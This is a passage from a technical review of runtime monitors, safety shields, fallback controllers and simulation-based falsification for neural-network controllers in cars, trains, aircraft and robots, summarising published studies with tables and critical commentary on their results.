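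Overwriting is safe but can intervene more than necessary. Suppose the motorway car is 50 metres behind the car ahead and both are travelling at 20 metres per second. Its network scores accelerating at 7, holding speed at 2 and braking at 1. The envelope forbids accelerating at this gap but allows holding speed. A monitor that always substitutes the fallback would make the car brake. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) introduced justified speculative control, which removes the forbidden actions, then takes the highest-scoring action that remains. With this method, the car would hold its speed.

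Fulton and Platzer tested this on a simplified cruise-control problem. Their learner stored its scores in a table instead of a neural network. After 100,000 training steps, they ran the resulting controllers from 12,848 starting states:

| Outcome | Ordinary learning | Justified speculative control |
|---|---|---|
| Crashed | 10,492 | 0 |
| Fell behind and lost the lead car | 2,284 | 12,375 |
| Followed steadily | 72 | 473 |

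The monitor prevented every crash, but the car followed properly from fewer than 4% of the starting states. Fulton and Platzer write that fewer cars fell behind with the monitor than with ordinary learning, but their table contradicts this.

The "speculative" part begins when the plant stops matching the model. The monitor then allows any action, on the reasoning that an inaccurate model is no longer a good basis for forbidding actions. To test this, Fulton and Platzer randomly moved the two cars 2 units closer together, with 5% probability. Depending on the controller, three to seven of the starting states led to a crash. When the probability was 50%, the standard version crashed from 41 starting states, and a version that also rewarded the learner for returning to states that the model describes crashed from 34. These results are encouraging, but they come from one small simulation and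 no proof covers them.

### How often the fallback takes over

A monitor that rejects too many commands removes the benefit of using the network. At 5 centimetres from the obstacle, VeriPhy's robot could move forward at 10 centimetres per second and cover only 2.2 centimetres before its next decision. Its monitor rejects this command because the envelope tests the top speed rather than the chosen one. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (2022), a survey, describes similar overcaution in a method that can use only simple linear formulas for its safety boundary. It also describes a monitor that estimates disturbances during operation so that it doesn't always have to assume the worst case.

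Engineers can also enlarge the region in which the network may act. In *Formally Verified Switching Logic for Recoverability of Aircraft Controller*, Lal, McKinnis and colleagues (2021) paired a neural controller with a conventional linear one. They wanted the network to fly as much as possible so that it could learn in flight, with the linear controller ready to prevent or recover from a stall. Experts had already defined a safe zone for the linear controller by examining problem-free flights, but the zone was small.

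The linear controller's command is a fixed matrix times the aircraft's state $x$, so under this controller the modelled aircraft follows $\dot x = Cx$. The equation $\dot x = -Cx$ runs the same motion backwards. Lal and colleagues followed this reversed motion from the safe zone to find states from which the linear controller would return the aircraft to the zone within a time limit. They computed sets of these states only at separate moments, so the enlarged zone can be too small but, in the model, never too large.

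They then simulated a flight with sharp turns on the aircraft's own computers:

| Time limit for recovery | Steps flown by the network | Steps flown by the linear controller |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3,181 | 220 |
| 0.15 | 3,269 | 132 |
| 0.25 | 3,295 | 106 |
| 0.35 | 3,345 | 56 |

The linear controller's share fell from 6.5% to 1.6%, but the guarantee became weaker. Inside the original zone, the linear controller keeps the aircraft from ever stalling, while in the enlarged zone the aircraft may stall but recovers within the limit. Both guarantees also depend on the experts' zone, which nobody proved safe.

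Maderbacher and colleagues enlarge the proven region during operation, and only where the advanced controller's commands would lead. When a command would take the plant outside the region, their software calculates what the baseline controller would do from there. If the software can prove that the baseline controller would keep the plant safe, it adds those states to the region, and the advanced controller may then enter them. If the proof fails, the software can look for a patch, a short sequence of commands that leads back into the region, and add it to the baseline controller.

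A test of this approach used a simulated racing car whose baseline controller steers to the middle of the track and stops. The software started without any proven region. When it added small sets of states, the baseline controller took over in 123 of 15,000 control cycles (0.8%). With larger sets, the software needed 803 successful proofs instead of 2,945, but more attempts failed and the baseline controller took over 268 times. On two Formula 1 circuits, the number of new proofs dropped after the first lap and settled at around 40 per lap.

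An ordinary check took about 10 milliseconds, but each new proof could take up to a second. A car that cannot wait that long can switch to the baseline controller and use the finished proof later. Searching for patches took 4 hours for ten simulated laps of one circuit and 18 hours for the other, so Maderbacher and colleagues recommend doing it in a simulator before deployment. Their advanced controllers followed fixed waypoints and contained no neural network, and the modelled car could change speed instantly. The method treats the advanced controller as a black box, so its safety argument would also apply to a neural network, but a network that behaves less regularly might need many more proofs.

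### Two checks on a train

An additional check can make a system less safe. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues, 2024) studies a driverless train in a shunting yard. A neural network recognises signals in place of a driver. The rest of the control system is a formal model in B, a method related to Event-B, and is safe if the network recognises every signal correctly.

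The train controller has two protections against detection errors by the neural network. A safety shield in the B model contains a map of the signals. It ignores any signal that the network reports elsewhere, and it stops the train if the network reports nothing where the map shows one. A certificate checker uses conventional image processing to look for expected features, such as outlines, in the part of the picture where the network found a signal. If it does not find them, it rejects the detection.

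For each simulated step, the software picked a random photograph that matched the train's position and the state of the signals. The photographs came from videos of the real track, and the real network and checker processed them. The surroundings then changed with a probability of 25%, for example when a signal switched, and otherwise the train moved. Gruteser and colleagues ran 500 simulations of each combination, including one in which the checker left stop signals alone:

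| | No checker | Checker ignores stop signals | Checker tests all signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe runs without the shield | 100% | 100% | 63.2% |
| Distance without the shield | 6.4 | 6.1 | 221.2 |
| Safe runs with the shield | 82.8% | 80.4% | 63.0% |
| Distance with the shield | 247.8 | 247.0 | 216.8 |

Without the shield or the checker, the train was perfectly safe, but only because it hardly moved. The network soon reported a stop signal that did not exist, so the train stopped before reaching a real one. Adding either the shield or the checker solved this problem, and the train travelled more than 200 units. But only 63.0% of runs were safe with both, compared with 82.8% with the shield alone.

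Gruteser and colleagues inspected the failed runs and found that the checker had rejected correct detections. In the dangerous sequence, the network first recognises a signal that permits the train to proceed, which satisfies the shield. The signal then changes to stop. The network recognises this too, but the checker rejects the detection, so the train keeps its earlier permission and passes the stop signal. Some stop signals were particularly hard for the checker to confirm.

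The results for the checker that ignored stop signals support this explanation. Safety returned to 80.4%, and with 500 runs of each kind, the remaining difference from 82.8% could be due to chance. A monitor on a car's commands replaces a rejected command with braking, whereas this checker removed what would have made the train brake. Engineers therefore have to work out what the machine will do after each rejection, as well as how often the monitor is right.

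Even the best moving combination had a dangerous situation in 17% of runs. Gruteser and colleagues attribute the remaining danger to their imperfect network and the signals it missed. The figures do not estimate a real train's accident rate, because consecutive photographs were random rather than from one continuous journey.

### Relying on the same sensors

A monitor that receives the same wrong measurement as the network may approve a dangerous command. On the rover built by Nesti and colleagues, the monitor uses laser distance measurements rather than camera images, because lighting and perspective make distances from images less reliable. The network steers using the same laser measurements, so if the laser misses an obstacle, the network may drive the rover towards it and the monitor will not intervene. Nesti and colleagues recorded no such failure in their tests. They recommend a separate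 check for sensor faults but did not build one.

Lal and colleagues had a version of this problem with their aircraft. Low-cost sensors cannot measure its angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air that determines whether it stalls, so software has to estimate it. The estimate can quickly become wrong when the aircraft is far from steady flight, which is when switching controllers most depends on it. Filtering out sensor noise helps but delays the measurements, which can delay the switch and leave the network in control for too long.

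Checking the plant against the model catches only some of these errors. VeriPhy's robot raises an alarm if the measured distance is shorter than the model allows, but accepts any reading that is too long. Its sensor detected obstacles about 94% of the time, and a missed obstacle raises no alarm because it looks like a clear path.

*Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems whose true state the controller cannot fully observe. This answers the objection when engineers know how large the errors can be and can add a margin for them. If the sensor misses an object altogether, the monitor needs another source of information, such as the train's map. The map shows where a signal should be, but not whether it is set to stop.

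### Handing control back to a person

When the old controller was a person, keeping it as the fallback means asking that person to take over at short notice. The Simplex condition shows how much this costs. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second and the motorway car holds its speed for $r$ seconds after the alarm, until its driver brakes. If the lead car brakes as hard as it can at the moment of the alarm, the gap at that moment must exceed

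$$20r + 20 \text{ metres}$$

An automatic fallback that brakes at once needs 20 metres to stop. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds needs 50 metres, and one who has stopped watching and takes 10 seconds to react needs 220. A monitor that allows for an inattentive driver would sound the alarm in most ordinary traffic, but one that assumes an attentive driver would often sound it too late.

Drivers and pilots may also lose skill if the network does nearly all the driving or flying, and they get less practice as the network improves. None of the monitoring studies above tested a human fallback, so they provide no evidence on how quickly skill fades. The accidents that Alves and colleagues describe, in which crews failed to monitor their instruments, support the concern about late reactions more directly than the one about lost practice. Regular manual driving or flying could maintain the skill,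 but it would bring back some of the risks of manual control.

Switching too often between two stable controllers can also make the combined system unstable. *The design and analysis of steering interactions* (Kaustubh, 2014) models a driver and an automatic steering system as the two modes of a hybrid automaton, and calculates how long each should keep control to avoid this instability. If the automation steers for 1.5 seconds, the driver should then steer for at least 8.8 seconds before another switch. The modelled driver is a set of equations that begins steering as soon as the mode changes, so the result helps engineers design a smooth handover but does not show that a real driver would be ready for one.

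A more promising arrangement is for an automatic fallback to take the urgent action and leave the person a decision that can wait. On Nesti and colleagues' rover, the safe controller stops the vehicle when an obstacle is too close, and a human operator must acknowledge the stop before the network can drive again. When the researchers threw a cardboard box into the rover's path, the safe controller triggered the stop within a tenth of a second of detecting it. The operator did not have to react quickly or steer well. This works where stopping is safe, but an aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its automatic fallback would have to keep it flying safely until a pilot was ready to take over.

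## What simulation can and cannot show

Envelopes, proofs and monitors depend on a model simple enough to reason about. A simulator can run the complete machine in much more detail, including the network, the code around it, the sensors and the fallback. Engineers use simulators to compare the old and new controllers on the same scenarios, estimate how often the new one fails, and search for failures.

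### Comparing the old and new controllers

In *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (2022), Song, Lyu and colleagues collected nine industrial systems with conventional controllers and trained reinforcement-learning networks to replace those controllers. The systems include cruise control, automatic parking, an engine's fuel supply, a chemical reactor and a wind turbine. For each system, they generated 100 random input signals, such as the lead car's acceleration over 50 seconds for cruise control, and ran the old and new controllers on them.

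They measured five things. The first was hard safety, which a controller passed if it never broke a fixed limit, such as the minimum distance between cars. The other four were how far it strayed from its target, how much of the time it stayed steady, how often it recovered promptly from a disturbance, and whether it did its job at all, since a controller can stay safe by doing nothing.

The old controllers matched or beat the networks on hard safety in seven of the nine systems. The networks did better in the other two, a steam condenser and a water tank, where the old PID controllers briefly overshot their limits. The networks did worse than the old controllers in parking and the wind turbine, which have several requirements or outputs to balance. These networks are about five years old, and newer training methods may produce better ones.

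In cruise control and fuel control, the old controller and the best network both completed all 100 runs without breaking the hard limit. To tell them apart, Song and colleagues used falsification. They tried four search algorithms, ran each 30 times on every controller, and allowed up to 300 simulations per search. They also tested mixed controllers, which combine the old controller with a network. The table shows how many of the 30 searches found a violation, using the most successful algorithm in each case:

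| Controller | Cruise control | Fuel control | Chemical reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old controller alone | 16 | 11 | 30 |
| Network alone | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed, switching according to the situation | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| Mixed, averaging the two commands | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Mixed, picking one at random every 0.1 s | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed, picking one at random every second | 3 | 30 | 30 |

Song and colleagues recommend switching between controllers according to the situation, which did best in most cases across all their measures. On safety alone, their results don't support this. In the cruise controller, the old controller took over when the gap was small, even though it was easier to break than the network. Mixing can also be less safe than using either controller alone. In fuel control, the best search algorithm broke the old controller in 11 searches and no algorithm broke the network, but a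 mixture that picked between them every second failed in all 30.

Handing control back to the old controller helps only if the old controller is safer. In *Mosaic* (unrelated to the NCubeV algorithm of the same name), Xie, Song and colleagues (2023) tested a monitor that hands control back when it predicts danger. With one cruise-control network, the monitor raised the share of time spent at a safe distance from 51% to 98%, but lowered the share that met the speed requirement from 91% to 64%. With one fuel-control network, it lowered the safe share from 84% to 76%, because the old controller's own safe share was only 72%.

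*Race to Recovery* (2026), a more recent paper, compares a learned recovery controller with two conventional ones on cars that have started to lose control. All three were run from the same set of starting states, some of them more extreme than any in the learned controller's training. The learned controller outperformed both conventional ones. One of these can only steer and keeps the car at its initial speed, so it is a weak baseline. The other uses model predictive control and is a fairer one. The comparison had to be experimental because no formal guarantee is available for the learned controller.

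### Estimating a failure rate

A hundred clean runs are weaker evidence than they sound. Suppose each run fails with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that $n$ runs all pass is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

where the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After $n$ clean runs, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below this value, because a controller with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of such a good record.

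If a controller has no failures in 100 simulated runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3%. For 1,000 runs, the bound is just under 0.3%, which still allows a failure every 400 trips, or every 200 days for a car that makes two trips a day. Verification has disproved the safety of one highway-driving network that had no crashes in 1,000 runs.

To show that a failure rate is below one in a million, engineers need about three million runs without a failure. Xie and colleagues' cruise simulations took between 8 and 28 seconds each. At 12 seconds per run, three million runs would take 417 days on one computer or about four days on 100, which is feasible. But each run covers only 50 seconds of driving, so one failure in a million runs is one in about 14,000 hours of driving. At that rate, a fleet of a million cars, each driven for an hour a day, could have 72 failures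 a day.

If one run fails, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$. Engineers who then retrain the network to remove the fault have to start counting again, because the earlier runs tested a different controller. They also need new runs if they chose the network because it passed all its tests. For example, if they train 20 networks that each fail in 3% of runs and test each one 100 times, there is a 62% chance that at least one passes every test. Its results would then look like evidence of a failure rate below 3%.

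The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. The airship network described earlier flew 30,000 steps without a crash, but each step began where the previous one ended, so these were not 30,000 independent trials.

The scenarios must also occur as often in the simulator as they do in real use. If a network fails whenever the lead car brakes as hard as it can, and the simulator never generates such braking, three million runs will not reveal the failure. Engineers can deal with a known rare situation by simulating it separately. Suppose hard braking happens on one trip in 10,000. Then 3,000 hard-braking runs without a failure bound the network's failure rate in that situation at 0.1%, so hard braking adds at most one failure per ten million trips. Establishing the same bound with randomly sampled trips would take 30 million of them. The calculation depends on how rare the situation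 is, which engineers have to learn from real roads.

Finally, the simulator must closely match the real system. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that a learned controller may fail when observations, contacts or dynamics differ substantially from those in its training. Testing a network in the simulator it was trained in can bias a comparison with the old controller, because the network may have learned to exploit the simulator's errors, while a hand-written control law has had less opportunity to do so.

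An inaccurate model can also hurt a conventional controller. *Sharing the Control Authority Between Deep Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2026) simulates controllers that limit queues on a road network. Model predictive control kept violations of the queue limits close to zero when its internal model matched the simulated roads, but not when the model was wrong. One mixed controller, in which a neural network regulated traffic entering from the ramps, kept violations small in both cases. Another, trained with a different algorithm, had larger violations when the model was wrong. Engineers who tested only with a matching model would have missed this difference.

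### Turning a requirement into a number

Random runs are inefficient at finding rare failures, because a run that nearly fails counts the same as one that is perfectly safe. Falsification uses the near misses. Engineers write the requirement in signal temporal logic, a language for statements about signals over time, and software calculates each run's robustness. This number is positive if the run satisfied the requirement and negative if it violated it, and its size shows by how much.

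| Requirement | Robustness |
|---|---|
| Speed is at most 120 now | 120 − speed |
| Not A | Robustness of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | The lower of the two |
| A or B | The higher of the two |
| A holds throughout a period | The lowest value of A in that period |
| A holds at some time in a period | The highest value of A in that period |

The same run can meet one requirement and fail another. Suppose the gap to the lead car starts 6 metres above the required distance, then drops to 3 metres below it. Four seconds after the drop began, the gap has risen to 2 metres above the required distance, and it stays there. The run fails the requirement "the gap is never too small", with a robustness of −3. It meets the requirement "whenever the gap is too small, it recovers within five seconds", with a robustness of 2, because every five-second period includes a moment when the gap is at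 least 2 metres above the required distance.

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) describes a simulated car with an automatic transmission whose speed must stay at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds. To look for a violation, the search chooses seven throttle settings and three brake settings, spread evenly over 50 seconds, and the simulator fills in the values between them. In one run, the driver holds full throttle and starts to release it after about 17 seconds. The speed peaks at 119.6 within the first 20 seconds, so the robustness, which is the limit minus the peak speed in that period, is about 0.4. If the driver keeps the throttle fully open instead, the speed reaches 120.2 and the robustness is about −0.2, which makes this run a counterexample to the requirement.

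A search algorithm automates this process. It changes the inputs slightly, runs the simulator again, and keeps the change if the robustness falls. Simulated annealing, a common method, sometimes also keeps a change that raises the robustness by $\Delta$. It does this with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where the "temperature" $T$ falls as the search goes on. With $\Delta = 0.2$, the probability is 37% when $T$ is 0.2 and 2% when $T$ is 0.05. Early in the search, the algorithm can therefore leave a region of low robustness that contains no violation.

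Random sampling found no violation of the speed requirement in ten attempts of up to 1,500 simulations each. For 15,000 clean runs, the $3/n$ formula would give an upper bound of 0.02% on the failure rate. Yet a driver can break the requirement by holding the accelerator to the floor. Random inputs almost never include this behavior, so the bound would be correct for them but badly wrong for real driving, where people do hold the pedal down.

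### Why the search is harder with a network

A search may need hundreds of simulations, and a large network makes each one slower. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems*, timed 50 searches on a car that a network steers along a road. Running the network took 409 seconds, or 79% of the total. They therefore replaced the network during the search with a proxy program, in this case a single formula:

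$$\text{steering} = 0.207 \times \text{angle} - 0.313 \times \text{distance} - 0.272$$

The angle is between the car's heading and the road, and the distance is from the centre line. The formula only approximates the network, so the tool reruns every violation it finds with the real network in control. If the violation does not recur, it was spurious, and the tool adjusts the formula to match the network more closely before continuing.

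On eight systems, every search with proxy programs found a real violation, compared with 54.5% of searches with an established tool. On the five systems where both tools succeeded, the proxy method took 2.6 seconds per violation instead of 33.2. However, Shi and colleagues chose these eight systems from a set of 15, leaving out the seven whose controllers had never violated a requirement in earlier experiments. Success on controllers already known to be unsafe doesn't show how well the method would find a rare fault in a controller with no known violations.

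The proxy method also spreads its searches across requirements by targeting one limit at a time, usually chosen at random. On the steered car, the established tool repeatedly found violations of the angle limits but never of the limits on distance from the centre line. Across the eight systems, Shi and colleagues' searches found violations of 84% of the individual limits, compared with 35% for the established tool. Engineers with a list of safety properties need this coverage because a search can otherwise keep violating one easily broken property and miss violations of the others.

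A search can also get stuck at inputs where every small change raises the robustness, even though quite different inputs would cause a violation. Xie and colleagues say that this happens easily with AI-based controllers. To address it, they build a rough map of the closed loop from 20,000 random runs. They compress each state to three numbers, divide the range of each number into ten intervals, and treat each resulting box as one state. They then count how often each action led from one box to another. If braking in box A led to box B in 30 of 40 recorded runs, that move has a probability of 75% in the map.

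The map marks a box as unsafe if any recorded state inside it was unsafe or nearly unsafe. The search uses the map to find inputs that probably lead to an unsafe box within ten steps, then searches near those inputs in the full simulator. The map's labels were correct for 92.22% of the states tested, but only 86% in cruise control, where the state is more complicated.

This method gave the best results in 13 of 16 problems. In one cruise problem, the map-guided search succeeded in 14 out of 30 attempts, random sampling in 5, and an established search tool in none. The established tool may have done worse than random sampling because it kept getting stuck. A few results in the published table have the same times and simulation counts as results for other problems, so some of the figures may be misprints.

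Later methods get more information from each simulation. In *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026) fit equations to the runs so far, calculate the input that should break the requirement most severely, and try it on the real system. If the requirement still holds, they add the new run to the data and refit the equations. They test this on a magnet that a neural network keeps floating at a chosen height.

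Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues instead use a language model to propose each input. They give it the requirement, the names of the signals and the results of earlier runs, so it can use the fact that full throttle makes a car go faster. When they hid the names and the requirement from one small model, it needed 25 simulations on average to find an input that broke the speed limit, and it failed in one of ten attempts. When they included this information, it needed 1.4 on average and always succeeded. Using GPT-5 mini, now an old model, their method beat the best competition tool on 12 of 21 requirements and tied with it on two.

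Both methods have been tried on the floating magnet, with very different results:

| Requirement for the magnet | Random sampling | Kötz and colleagues | Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settles within two seconds of straying from its target | 10 of 10 attempts | 10 of 10, in at most four rounds | 1 of 10 |
| The same, with a wider tolerance | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10, in at most four rounds | 0 of 10 |
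| Rises and settles correctly in the first three seconds | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10, after 4.8 experiments on average | 10 of 10, each on the first simulation |

Each method almost always breaks a requirement that is hard for the other to break. Similarly, each of Song and colleagues' four algorithms failed to break some controller that another one broke. A zero for a network in their table could therefore mean either that the network has no violations or that the search missed them. Xie and colleagues later tested a cruise network, trained with the same algorithm, against a stricter distance requirement. The established tool again found no violations in 30 attempts, but the map-guided search found violations in four.

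A search that finds no failures doesn't give a failure rate either. The $3/n$ formula applies to runs drawn as in real use, and the runs in a search are chosen to provoke failures.

Engineers could also search for scenarios that the old controller handles safely and the new one does not. In these scenarios, $\rho_{\text{old}}$ is positive and $\rho_{\text{new}}$ is negative, where $\rho_{\text{old}}$ and $\rho_{\text{new}}$ are the robustness of the two controllers in the same scenario. None of the search studies above did this, but it would need only a second simulation for each candidate scenario.

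### Simulation compared with proof

The main advantage of simulation is that engineers can test the system they intend to use. The water tank in the benchmark of Song and colleagues has 919 blocks, and engineers can run it without first simplifying them or deriving an envelope. Simulation also runs the code around the network, so a mix-up between feet and metres would probably be obvious on the first run. It can also reveal faults that arise between components, as when simulated train runs showed that an extra check on signals made the train less safe.

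Advocates of proof can reply that a simulator is also a model, and that even millions of runs cover only a tiny part of what can happen, which is how testing missed the airship's fault. A proof by induction can also show that a property holds for unlimited time, which simulation cannot do because every run has to end.

One simulated collision refutes a claim of safety in the simulator, however the search found it, but no number of runs without a violation can establish that a network never leaves its envelope. A proof can establish this for the model, although a failed proof attempt may mean only that the tool was too weak. It therefore makes sense to search for violations first, since this takes little effort and there is no point in trying to prove a false claim, and to attempt a proof once the searches stop finding any.

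After a proof succeeds, simulation can test its assumptions. The motorway envelope assumes that the car can always brake at 5 metres per second squared or more. Engineers can write this as a requirement in signal temporal logic, then search a detailed simulator for combinations of slope, load, tyre wear and brake temperature that violate it. If full braking delivers only 4.8 in one of the runs, the proof is still correct, but it doesn't cover that car in those conditions.

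## A highway car controller checked from model to simulation

The ABZ conference on formal methods asked participants in its June 2025 meeting to stop a car with a neural controller from hitting other cars on a simulated motorway. The organisers supplied a written specification, a simulator called highway-env and some networks they had already trained. Prebet and colleagues, whose motorway envelope and refinement proof appear in earlier sections, also checked real networks against that envelope, added a monitor and a shield, and ran everything in the simulator. They had no old controller to compare with and no record of what human drivers do for safety. Their study therefore tests the third and fourth premises of the preservation argument, that the model covers reality and that the network stays inside the envelope, but not the first two.

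### The task and the proof

The controlled car follows other cars along a single straight lane. At each decision, the network receives the position and speed of the controlled car and of up to four others. It scores three actions (braking, holding speed and accelerating), and the car takes the one with the highest score, or the slower one if two tie.

With the scores written as $y_1, y_2, y_3$, the refinement that Prebet and colleagues proved between the network-shaped controller and the envelope is

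$$\mathit{model}_{\text{network}} \;\le\; \big(y_1 := *;\ y_2 := *;\ y_3 := *;\ \mathit{model}_{\text{envelope}}\big)$$

The three assignments on the right let the scores take any values, because the envelope never changes them itself.

To check a particular network, they needed a condition that contains only its inputs and scores. The formula they derived with ModelPlex also contained clock readings and the cars' current accelerations, which the network does not receive. They simplified the formula and proved the two versions equivalent, assuming that the software around the network converts scores into accelerations correctly. The script for this proof had size 326, making it the longest in the study and almost four times as long as the script for the safety proof.

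### A network with a clean test record

The first network had two layers of 256 units and learned in the simulator's ordinary traffic. Prebet and colleagues ran it 1,000 times in that traffic and another 1,000 times behind a car that braked hard, with the controlled car's own brakes delivering only their guaranteed minimum. Every run began inside the invariant, so a controller that braked in time could have avoided every collision. Prebet and colleagues gave the full results in their conference talk:

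| | Network alone | With monitor | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes in ordinary traffic | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average reward in ordinary traffic | 17.63 | 16.72 | 17.63 |
| Crashes behind a braking car | 99.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Average reward behind a braking car | 5.44 | 16.47 | 16.47 |

The reward is the simulator's measure of how well the car drove. The network had no crashes in ordinary traffic, which supports an upper bound of about 0.3% on the crash rate there, but it crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs when the car ahead behaved differently.

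In ordinary traffic, the monitor's forced braking reduced the reward by about 5%. The shield uses justified speculative control, so it could choose a permitted action other than braking, and it did not reduce the reward. Part of that advantage may come from a weakness in the shield, which stops restricting actions when the car is outside the invariant, whereas the monitor still accepts only braking there.

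Prebet and colleagues' claim that the monitor and shield provably avoid these crashes is true in the model, but the simulator departs from the model in several ways. A standard shield also checks whether the surroundings behave as modelled, which would have switched the shield off in most states. The researchers relaxed this check to a test of whether the car was inside the invariant, then had to widen the test's speed limits because the simulator sometimes produced speeds below zero or above the maximum. The monitor was a Python program without VeriPhy's guarantees about the final machine code. The proof therefore does not fully cover the zeros in the table, which are good test results, each with the usual 0.3% bound.

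For a road with one other car, NCubeV then searched for states inside the invariant in which the network chose a forbidden action. In 3.6 hours it listed 14,917 regions of such states. Prebet and colleagues started simulated runs from a representative state in each region. They found 3,593 crashes behind a braking car and 538 in ordinary traffic, all 538 of which braking would have prevented. So the network could crash even in ordinary traffic, where it had just completed 1,000 runs without a crash, if it started from a state that the earlier tests had missed.

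### Retraining on harder traffic

For the second network, Prebet and colleagues made the training harsher. Each other car had a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop at each decision, and so about an 80% chance of doing so at least once in ten decisions. They also started 80% of the training runs inside the invariant, where good driving can still prevent a crash. Because the time needed to check a network grows exponentially with its size, they cut the network to two layers of 16 units. They also simplified the brakes by assuming that full braking always slows the car at exactly 5 metres per second squared.

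The retrained network drove 1,000 times behind a braking car without a crash. Its average reward was 16.08, close to what the first network had achieved only with a monitor or shield. The two results are only roughly comparable because the braking assumptions differed.

The controller still failed the check. NCubeV found 11,059 unsafe regions in 1.9 hours, this time for traffic with one to four other cars. Runs that started in these regions produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 behind a braking car.

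### Why these counts are not crash rates

NCubeV selected all 11,059 starting states because the second network makes a mistake in each one. As in a falsification search, they are not a representative sample of driving, so the 8,713 crashes do not mean that the network crashes 79% of the time.

The regions also differ in size, and their number depends partly on how the tool divides the inputs. Suppose a network's only fault is that it holds its speed at gaps between 20 and 21 metres when both cars travel at 20 metres per second. NCubeV might report this as one region or as several hundred. Every run started in that range might crash if the car ahead brakes, but a car that always slows down at 50 metres would never get that close unless it started there.

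For the same reasons, the increase from 538 crashes to 4,852 doesn't show that retraining made the network worse. The two networks have different numbers of units, and NCubeV checked them with different numbers of cars and different assumptions about the brakes. On the one test that resembles driving behind a braking car, the second network did far better.

The counts show that neither network always stays inside the envelope, and that leaving it can lead to collisions in the simulator. Engineers can also use the list of regions to repair the networks by starting new training runs inside those regions, as Teuber and colleagues did.

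### Where the model and the simulator disagree

Prebet and colleagues trace most of the networks' faults to differences between the simulator and the written specification, on which they based their model.

| | Specification and model | Simulator as supplied |
|---|---|---|
| The action "brake" | The car slows down | The target speed drops by one step, and the car may speed up |
| The car ahead | May brake as hard as it can at any time | Rarely brakes hard |
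| The controlled car's brakes | Deliver at least a guaranteed minimum | Always deliver the maximum |
| Starting states | Any state from which braking prevents a crash | Apparently only a small part of these |
| Movement | Continuous | In short steps |

The first row meant that the proof did not apply to the networks the organisers had supplied. Those networks raise or lower a target speed $v_r$ in steps of 5, and a simple control law then sets the acceleration in proportion to $v_r - v$, where $v$ is the car's speed. If the car is travelling at 10 with a target of 20, "brake" lowers the target to 15 and the car still accelerates. Similarly, "faster" can make the car brake if the new target is still below its speed. Prebet and colleagues discovered this by examining the supplied networks by hand, and trained their own with actions that set the acceleration directly.

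That option was also easy to misconfigure. The simulator takes a minimum and a maximum acceleration. If a programmer supplies a list of actions by mistake, it spaces the actions evenly between the first two entries and gives no warning. The list −5, 0, 5 would produce −5, −2.5 and 0, so the car could not accelerate.

The second row shows why the first network braked too late. The other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, equations that physicists developed to study traffic jams. Cars that follow it seldom make emergency stops, so the network hardly ever encountered one. The network also learned to rely on full braking power because the simulator always provided it.

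In the last row, 181 of the second network's crashes in ordinary traffic and 40 of those behind a braking car still happened when the researchers made the car brake fully from the start, although the safety proof rules this out. The cause was the simulator's use of the Euler method, which in its simplest form moves a car at constant speed for a short step and then updates the speed. A braking car therefore travels slightly too far in each step. From 20 metres per second, braking at 5 metres per second squared, the true stopping distance is 40 metres. The method gives 41 metres with ten steps per second and 40.1 with 100. A car that starts braking 40.5 metres from a stationary obstacle therefore crashes in the simulation with ten steps per second, but stops in time with 100 steps and in reality.

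With finer steps, these crashes under full braking disappeared, but in almost all cases the car still crashed with the network in control, so numerical error does not explain those crashes. The error can also hide crashes, because the same method understates how far an accelerating car travels.

### Which one should change

The consequences of a disagreement between the simulator and the model depend on which one allows more. If the simulator allows less than the model, as with the gentle cars ahead and the perfect brakes, a proof about the model still covers everything that happens in the simulator, but training and testing become too easy. If the simulator does something that the model excludes, as when "brake" speeds the car up, the proof no longer covers the simulated car. This is refinement again, with the simulator in place of the new system.

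Prebet and colleagues treated the model as correct throughout and changed the simulator. They justify this on the grounds that the specification describes braking the same way the model does. They acknowledge, however, that the simulator will sometimes be right and that many projects have no such specification. They also ask whether they should have built a different model instead of changing the network's actions.

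Whether to change the model or the simulator depends on the real car that both are supposed to describe. Real cars move continuously and real drivers make emergency stops, so the simulator should change for those rows. The right meaning of "brake" is less clear, because a manufacturer might well let the network set a target speed and leave the pedals to an existing control law. The simulator's version would then be accurate, and engineers would have to add the target speed and the control law to the model, find a new invariant and prove it again. Changing the simulator instead would save that work, but the proof, though valid, would not apply to the manufacturer's car.

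It would be just as wrong to fit the model to the simulator without checking it against real traffic. If engineers assumed that cars ahead brake only as gently as the Intelligent Driver Model usually makes them, the envelope would be wider and the first network would break it less often. But the assumption would be false whenever a driver braked harder, for example to avoid a deer. Engineers need measurements from real cars and real traffic to settle such questions, and this study has none because it took place entirely in simulation.

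### How other teams treated the same problem

Several teams left the supplied networks unchanged and corrected the networks' actions from outside. In *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues compared the gap with the safe distance from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and replaced the network's action with "slower" if the gap was too short. They report 210 crashes without this enforcer and one with it.

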